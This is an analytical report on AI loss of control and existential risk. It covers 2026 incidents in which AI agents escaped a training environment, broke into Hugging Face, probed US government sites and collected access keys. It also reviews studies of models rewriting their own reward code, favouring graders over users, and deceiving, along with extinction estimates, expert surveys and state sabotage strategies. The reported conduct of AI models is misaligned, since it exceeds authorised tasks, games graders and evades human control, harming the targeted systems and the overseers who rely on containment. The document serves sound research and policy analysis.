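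OpenAI paused training again in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, and reports that the kill switch failed. A kill switch can fail without the model resisting it, so the failure is evidence more about the safeguard than about the model's aims. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

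Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. Others found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the department's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

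On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is evidence against the claim that competition will make companies deploy dangerous agents, since OpenAI held back a product its rivals would have had to match. But withholding a model from customers does not contain it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

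Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that internal tests found hard to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Employees can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but a news report of their opinions can't replace the test results. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

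### The experimental evidence

The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues shows how weak the evidence was before these incidents. They identified eight abilities and tendencies that could contribute to loss of control, then looked for experiments on each. Three of them independently judged whether each experiment measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that ability or tendency, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. The review contains 25 assessments because some of the 19 studies covered more than one ability or tendency.

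| Property | Assessments for and against | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 for | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a different goal that fits the training) | 1 for | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
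| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the property but has significant flaws. The work on self-preservation is typical. One study put 16 models in a crisis where harmful action was the only way to preserve their goal, so they may only have been solving the problem they were given. In a study of reward hacking by Denison and colleagues, models learned to exploit easy tasks and then, without further training, sometimes rewrote the code that set their own rewards. They did this less than 1% of the time in new settings, but training them not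 to cheat did not eliminate it.

None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment could score well on this for the most dangerous abilities, because researchers cannot let an agent attack real people as a test. The companies and AISI have now accidentally let agents attack real people.

The incidents strengthen the case for some properties much more than for others. They provide real-world examples of agency, reward hacking and deception, for which the review had evidence only from artificial settings. Their evidence on situational awareness is as mixed as that from the experiments: Opus 4.7 recognised a real target, while Mythos 5 reasoned its way from the right answer to a wrong one. Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out of its environment, so its incidents add no evidence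 of replication. The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence against self-preservation, because agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but might help the group cheat.

An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI may explain the agents' preoccupation with the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to act as its grader favors, even when the model has learned that people want something else. The experiment used an older model and left out the safety training meant to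 prevent this, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in the models companies sell.

### Ordinary failures or early cases

The incidents can be read as ordinary engineering failures. The agents were pursuing tasks people had given them, under conditions that made misconduct likely: exercises with no solution, safeguards switched off and, in two of the three cases, open internet access. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses the phrase "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish in a way its owner never intended. On this view, familiar remedies would help, such as better isolation, clearer instructions and someone watching the test.

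The other reading is that these are early, mild cases of the problem theorists predicted. The argument for loss of control does not require a machine to invent its own purpose, because Bostrom's reasoning about shared sub-goals applies equally to an agent with an assigned task. OpenAI's agents behaved much as that reasoning implies. Some stopped working on their exercises and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. Misunderstanding cannot explain all of this, since many of the agents had noted that the attack was outside their task.

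The two readings overlap, because an engineering failure can also be an early case of the danger. The evidence on how the agents behaved favours the second reading, because training had rewarded the wrong thing. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. But the incidents do not support the most disputed step in the argument, from seeking power for a task to permanently disempowering people. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and their recorded reasoning shows no wider goal.

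The incidents were also far from a permanent loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a definition that requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control to be extremely costly or impossible. AISI needed about an hour to regain control once it knew what was happening. OpenAI took much longer to notice, but it could still stop its agents by ending the tests. The paper also separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which can arise when many agents begin to coordinate in ways nobody planned. The Hugging Face attack had elements of both. The distinction matters because an automatic cut-off may be enough to end an accident, whereas an adversarial system would adapt to it.

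If the engineering reading is right, incidents should become rarer as companies seal their test environments, remove impossible tasks and reward agents for giving up. The remaining incidents should mostly involve tests with the safeguards off, and newer models should stop sooner when they reach a real system, as Anthropic's unreleased model did. If the incidents are early cases of the predicted problem, each fix should work for a while and then fail against a more capable model. Misconduct should also spread to ordinary work on solvable tasks, and agents that now try to fool automated graders should start trying to fool their human overseers.

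The evidence so far is limited and mixed. The incidents on government websites happened in the summer, before most of the new safeguards, so they don't show whether those safeguards work. The escape on 20 September came afterwards and supports the second reading, as do the alignment failures in GPT-6.1 Astra. On the other side, OpenAI caught those failures before release. The number of reported incidents will be a poor guide, because it will rise if companies look harder, as Anthropic's did when it searched its old records, and fall if agents get better at hiding what they do.

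## When a loss of control would threaten humanity's existence

OpenAI lost control of its agents for days in July 2026, and nobody died. A loss of control would threaten humanity's existence only if the system also had power over things that people everywhere depend on, such as food, energy, weapons or government, and people could never take that power back. Neither the agents that broke into Hugging Face nor the AI system in the hypothetical power grid met those conditions.

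### Which disasters are existential

Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning in a 2002 paper. Such a risk threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He counts three kinds: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia.

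Both definitions depend more on permanence than on the number of deaths. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but Europe recovered. Likewise, an attack using AI that killed four billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Forecasters usually call such an event a global catastrophe, and often set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity within five years. A serious accident, such as an AI error that blacked out half a continent for a week, might kill thousands of people without changing humanity's prospects.

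The hardest outcome to classify is one in which people survive but have no say over their future. Suppose AI systems ran every government, bank and army, kept everyone well fed, and could not be overruled. This could happen without anyone dying, but people's descendants could have only the future that the systems allowed. On Ord's definition, this is an existential catastrophe if it closes off most of what humanity could have become. It might not be one if the systems kept acting on what people wanted, so two forecasters who expect the same world could disagree about whether to count it. Bostrom's definition is also hard to apply here because it refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which would include machines that replaced people.

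### Whether AI could kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, however many people it killed.

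The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Even if one launched all of the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries possess, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.

They could neither establish nor rule out that an engineered disease could cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. To cause extinction, the AI would therefore also have to reach and kill communities that had isolated themselves, while the people who kept its computers running were dying.

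Deliberately overheating the planet was the scenario that came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but found AI's role unclear. An AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide both the production and its effects from everyone who monitors the atmosphere.

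Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that in every scenario the AI would fail unless it had four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people until it succeeded, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. The incidents of 2026 included small examples of deception but nothing that suggests an AI was trying to cause extinction. Survival without people looks furthest off. An AI on its own would have to run power stations, replace broken chips and eventually manufacture new ones, whereas today's general-purpose models often fail even to control a simulated robot.

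Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone, though doing so would be immensely difficult. He also considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities unintentionally.

RAND's team imagined an AI that has to kill everyone while people can still fight back. The main reply, Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI already in control could make some people kill others or build weapons for it, and would have no reason to hurry. This makes the killing easier, but it moves most of the difficulty to the earlier stage of taking control of the whole world against opposition.

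The claim that an AI must aim at extinction to cause it is also open to doubt. People have wiped out many species without wanting to, often by clearing land for farms. An AI that had permanently taken over and kept covering the land with power stations and factories could do the same to people. RAND's team studied three deliberate attacks, so their finding that extinction takes intent doesn't extend to this slower process.

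Extinction is also only one of Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe. An AI that needed people to maintain it would have a good reason to keep them alive, but could still permanently deprive them of any say in their future. The obstacles RAND identifies therefore make extinction less likely, but do much less to rule out disempowerment.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, including one in which nobody died. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), divides the argument into six steps and assigns a probability to each, assuming all the earlier ones hold.

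| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
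| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The last step is a judgement about value, which no experiment could settle. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also lists it as a separate claim from disempowerment.

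Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10% in 2022. Changing two of his six probabilities is enough to move the result that far. A reader who expects alignment to be harder and containment weaker might raise the third probability from 40% to 70% and the fifth from 40% to 60%, which gives 13.5%. Another reader, who agrees with Thorstad that most misalignment will be mild and with Narayanan and Kapoor that people can limit an AI's power, might set those two probabilities at 15% and 10%, which gives about 0.5%. The two results differ by a factor of 28, although the readers agree on the other four probabilities.

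Much of the progress since 2021 bears on the first two steps. Someone who now treats both as certain is left with

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

Greater capability and commercial demand can thus at most roughly double Carlsmith's original figure through those steps. On this argument, an estimate well above 10% needs evidence that alignment will fail or that people won't be able to contain the failure.

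Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also mislead. Someone who gives each of six steps a 60% chance ends up with less than 5%, while someone who gives each of them 70% ends up with 12%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that splitting a claim into many stages tempts people to assign each one a moderate probability, which makes the total too low. Carlsmith's estimate could be too low for a different reason, because it covers only AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended and so leaves out, for example, a dictator who used obedient AI to rule forever.

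### Surveys of experts

The most widely quoted survey is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, to which 2,778 AI researchers responded. One question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Even without the most extreme tenth of answers, the rest ranged from 0% to 70%.

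That question gives no date and combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who answered 5% may have expected everybody to live. The wording also affected the answers. Other respondents to the same survey were asked more narrowly whether people's inability to control AI would cause such an outcome. Their median answer was 10%, although a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics object that framing a question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

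Survey answers depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that put nearly the same question to an audience before the event. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, roughly ten times the researchers' median. People who go to an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already, but self-selection is probably not the whole explanation, because the Harvard survey also asked about "unimpeded" AI advances and took place more than two years later.

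The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The median probability that AI would cause this by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. For AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Both groups apparently thought, as RAND's team did, that killing a large part of humanity would be much easier than killing everyone. The superforecasters know less about AI, but the experts chose a field in which the danger is a common topic. Nobody can yet check which group is better at forecasts this long.

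Newer surveys mostly cover catastrophes short of extinction. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
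|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts thought rapid AI progress would raise the risk by 2100 about fivefold. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters wrote that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead to protective rules. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a catastrophe of this size from any cause a 15% chance by 2100, so the experts attributed most of the danger this century to AI.

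Experts give higher probabilities when asked about disasters smaller than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, in three rounds so that they could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The survey counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to institutions. If organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%. Hurricane Katrina would meet the damage threshold, since it did over $100 billion of damage in 2005, but it killed fewer than 2,000 people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds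 for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Their figures are a reason to prepare for large accidents and attacks, but they are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher could take that position out of concern about extinction, lost jobs or cyberattacks, so the result cannot be converted into a probability of extinction.

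Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' had. The median was 10%, the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, and 88% of the answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Kauk cautions that these are not independent judgements, because the models learned from text that includes published surveys. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the risk may wrongly think that people agree on it.

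### Acting on uncertain numbers

The basic case for acting on such forecasts is arithmetic. The expected number of lives that an action saves is

(reduction in the probability of extinction) × (number of people alive).

The British mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety because he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify having many people think about the danger, though he doesn't claim to know how large it is. He reasons that with 8.3 billion people alive, cutting the probability of human extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points would save 8.3 million lives on average (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

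Even the lowest forecasts imply many expected deaths. Averaged over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to about 400,000 expected deaths a year, comparable to the roughly 600,000 from malaria. But malaria deaths are certain, and bed nets are known to prevent many of them, while nobody has shown how much any measure reduces the risk of extinction from AI.

Some philosophers also count the people who would never be born. Bostrom argued in 2013 that, if Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives, then reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives:

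10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8.

Critics see this as proof that the method can justify anything. Their best-known example is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands £10 and threatens to use magic to kill a thousand people if you refuse. You think the chance that he can do it is one in a trillion, so you refuse. He then raises the threat to a quadrillion people. Unless your estimate of that chance falls as fast as his threat grows, multiplying the chance by the number of deaths will eventually favour paying him. You would then be paying because he named a large enough number, even though he gave no evidence for it.

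This objection is powerful against arguments that rest on trillions of future people and a minute probability, but weaker against an argument about the people alive now, because their number limits how many lives could be lost. If the risk of extinction were one in ten billion, eliminating it would save less than one life on average, and governments could reasonably ignore it. Most of the forecasts above put the risk millions of times higher.

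Critics can still say that those forecasts are invented too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since 2024 that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the asteroid's orbit. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory of it, so the forecasts rest on personal judgement. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone "irresponsible" and objects to the certainty with which people make them.

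Klainerman's complaint applies to confident predictions of safety as well as of disaster. A government that does nothing because the probability is unknown still behaves as if it were low. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger against using a precise figure, such as 5%, to calculate how much a policy is worth. That calculation depends most on how far the policy would *change* the risk, which is even more uncertain. A research programme with a 1% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 830,000 lives on average. If it is equally likely to raise the risk by the same amount, perhaps because its results help companies build more powerful AI sooner, the average falls to zero. Survey respondents estimated how likely disaster is, and a government can't use those estimates to judge whether its programme would help.

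How accurate the risk estimate has to be depends on what the action costs. If a government values each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators do, 8.3 billion lives are worth $8.3 quadrillion. A $1 billion testing programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by about one in eight million. A halt to AI development that cost the world $10 trillion would have to lower it by about one in 830. People who put the risk at 0.5% and people who put it at 10% could easily agree on the testing programme, but their disagreement matters much more for the halt.

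Vermeer opposes halting AI development, which he argues makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits. He also doubts that forecasts of extinction help policymakers at all. He would instead reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the strongest greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, which would also protect people from disasters unrelated to AI. He supports research on AI safety because it can also prevent smaller and more certain harms.

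Money and attention spent on preventing extinction can't be spent on other problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues for dealing with more urgent harms first, because researchers have limited resources. Some measures address both current harms and extinction risk. A monitor that stops an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers protects patients now, and could also stop a more capable agent from gathering the resources it would need to resist control. Research on how to align a superintelligence helps people less today, so the case for funding it depends much more on the disputed probabilities of extinction.

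## Why security planners take up the threat, and how rivalry affects it

National security planners often have to prepare for events whose probability nobody knows. Their main tool is the national risk assessment, a government's ranking of possible emergencies by likelihood and impact. *National Risk Assessments*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that some governments work from selected scenarios, others try to cover every risk, and a few include military attack. A risk is different from a threat. A country can face a serious threat of earthquakes and still rate the risk as low because its buildings are strong and its rescue services are good.

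### Planning for what has never happened

Britain is a useful example because its government publishes much of its method. Officials keep a classified assessment and release a public version, most recently the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). For each risk, they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes as the worst plausible form the risk could take, once officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. In the 2023 edition, departments estimated how likely the scenario was within five years, or within two years for malicious risks such as terrorism. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, a likelihood below 0.2% scores 1 and one above 25% scores 5, while impact runs from 1 for "minor" to 5 for "catastrophic".

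Planners can prepare for a threat without an exact precedent. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) includes a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, sometimes called "disease X". Earlier pandemics give planners a rough idea of how quickly it might spread and how many hospital beds they would need. But they have no earlier case of people permanently losing control of AI, and the incidents of 2026 were too small to use as a substitute.

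The time limit also lowers the score of a speculative risk. If Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070 were spread evenly over the years, it would give about 0.5% in any five-year period, which scores 2 out of 5 for likelihood. If most of the danger comes later, the next five years might score 1. The impact score can't make up for this because the scale stops at 5. Suppose one disaster has a 10% chance of killing 50,000 people in Britain, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all 69 million. Both score 5 for impact, and the first scores much higher for likelihood, even though its expected deaths are 5,000 and the second's are 69,000.

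Planners have a rule against far-fetched scenarios because without one, anyone could push a favourite fear up the list of risks by imagining enough deaths, a version of the problem known as Pascal's mugging. Emergency planners also mostly prepare for consequences, whatever the cause. A hospital's generators are just as useful after an AI brings down the power grid as after a storm does. This approach fails for an existential catastrophe because there may be nobody able to respond afterwards, so any useful measure has to be taken beforehand.

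Loss of control also does not fit the usual categories, because an AI agent that breaks into a power company is neither an ordinary accident nor the act of a human enemy. Guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists expert groups in fields such as cybersecurity, natural hazards and economics, but none that specialised in AI.

Governments also look further ahead. A fact sheet on an earlier version of the UK's *National Security Risk Assessment* describes extending the period assessed to 20 years, and the UK's *Chronic Risks Analysis* now treats long-term challenges separately from acute emergencies. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies publish foresight reports, which describe several possible futures without predicting any of them. A speculative risk can enter a foresight report much more easily than a risk register, because nobody has to score it or pay to prepare for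 it.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, used the British intelligence community's scale of probability terms to judge how smaller wars affect terrorism and the chance of war between great powers. They did not use it for loss of control over AI, because they thought even rough estimates would give a false impression of precision.

### Four questions to ask of an official text

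Mentions of existential risk in government publications can therefore vary widely in significance, and four questions help readers judge them.

1. Which claim does the text accept: that AI could exceed human ability, that people could lose control of it, or that this could cause extinction? Accepting the first does not commit a government to the others.
2. What kind of document is it? A law binds people and a policy commits a government, whereas a foresight report only describes what might happen.
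3. Who is speaking? A minister can announce policy. An adviser, a contractor or an officer writing for a journal cannot, even under an official logo.
4. What measure follows? Money, legal powers, tests and emergency plans are better evidence of belief than strong language.

In a journal of the Marine Corps University Press, an American military publisher, Zweibelson urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI while averting the existential risks that would remain for any winner. This is one writer's argument rather than the view of the United States military. Zweibelson asks the military profession to advise policymakers, who remain free to ignore the advice.

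### Why a state might race despite the danger

A government that accepts all three claims could still decide to build superintelligence as fast as possible if it fears a rival's superintelligence more than losing control of its own.

A game shows how the two fears interact. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, they spend heavily and end up level, with 2 each. When racing carries no risk of catastrophe, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they could get by holding back together.

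Now suppose that racing can cause a catastrophe in which each state loses 10 points, whichever one caused it. The probability is 15% if one state races and 20% if both do. A state that races alone can expect 4 − 0.15 × 10 = 2.5 points. The full results for either state are as follows.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | −0.5 |
| It races | 2.5 | 0 |

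Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. The decision depends on trust. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, a state should also hold back when

3p − 0.5(1 − p) > 2.5p,

which is true when p is above 50%.

The required trust rises sharply if a state believes that a rival with superintelligence would end its independence. If coming second is therefore worth −5 instead of 1, the state should hold back only if it is at least 93% sure that the rival will too. Inspections with an 80% chance of finding a secret project early enough for the other state to catch up would lower the required trust to 72%. For a state without this belief, the same inspections would lower it from 50% to 17%.

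The game also explains why warnings about catastrophe may not stop a race that has already begun. A state whose rival is racing faces a 15% risk even if it holds back. Joining in adds five percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point, but keeping level with its rival raises the payoff by a full point. It would hold back only if its own racing added more than ten percentage points to the risk. Disagreement about the risk is also dangerous, because a government that thinks the risk is below 10% if it races alone will race even against a rival it trusts completely, and the rival will see this and race too.

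These numbers are invented, and the ordering of the outcomes matters more than the exact values. Real races also involve companies, not only states. Whether governments are in the first or second version of the game depends on how likely and how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

### RAND's five problems

Planners have reasons to care about AGI even if they doubt that people would lose control of it. Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, described several of them to a subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers.

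In his testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) begins with the possibility that AGI suddenly produces a decisive "wonder weapon", such as software that can cripple an enemy's computer systems in a first strike. The second problem is a broader shift in military power, for example if AI makes it much easier to find hidden forces. The third is a "malicious mentor" that guides people without expertise through building dangerous weapons. The fourth is an AI with enough autonomy to become an independent actor in the world, perhaps after breaking out of its confinement. The fifth is that the race to build AGI could cause instability, and even war, before anyone succeeds.

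Only the fourth problem depends on people losing control of AI. The others could arise from AI that does what its users want, so a defence ministry can take AGI seriously without believing that machines might turn against people.

Mitre advised the government to follow the technology closely, experiment with military uses, and plan for contingencies including loss of control and a sudden Chinese lead. The military experiments could make his fifth problem worse, because they would include a search for possible routes to a wonder weapon, and a rival that noticed the search would have more reason to start its own.

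### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to prevent a race to superintelligence by making it pointless. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that a state has to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that comes close to building one.

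Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would begin with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the computers and power supplies of data centres, then bomb the data centres, and as a last resort threaten other targets. They argue that burying data centres would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and spies and hackers could still get in.

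In the two-state game, suppose there is no risk of catastrophe, but a state that races alone has a 50% chance of being sabotaged and left with nothing. Its expected reward falls from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. The threat of sabotage could therefore deter even a government that doesn't believe humans could lose control of AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three alternatives to their proposal. They argue that leaving AI companies alone would let terrorists and hostile states obtain dangerous systems. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. A government that sought a monopoly through a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, would provoke rivals to attack the programme. In a race, they worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which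 perhaps 10,000 copies of an AI, each working 100 times as fast as a person, would develop better AI. They think people would probably lose control if they started this process at full speed.

They also expect officials to run that risk if the alternative is defeat, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The 15% risk in the game is 50,000 times as high.

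The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that cyberattacks could reliably stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres might, but the two leading countries, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research, and cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. But Rendall and colleagues add that the calculation could change if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A state might then risk nuclear war to stop it, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

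A state would also have trouble knowing when to act. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving customers, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not measure precisely how much the company's research had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information. A state that acted too early would be attacking an ordinary business, but waiting for certainty might leave it too late to act.

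Secret sabotage also fails to deter anyone who mistakes it for a software fault, and some break-ins have no government behind them. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* uses the attack on Hugging Face to imagine how an AI agent's hacking could start a world war. Hugging Face did not at first know who had broken in, and a government that was expecting sabotage might blame its rival for something a runaway agent did. That mistake would become more believable as two states prepared more openly to sabotage each other.

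Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these dangers, including agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets. These measures are sensible, but most require rivals to cooperate, which weakens the proposal's promise of stability without long treaty negotiations.

### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a state that joins an AI race risks losing it, starting a war, and losing control of its own AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. They think scholars of international relations have paid too little attention to the third, which could make the other two irrelevant.

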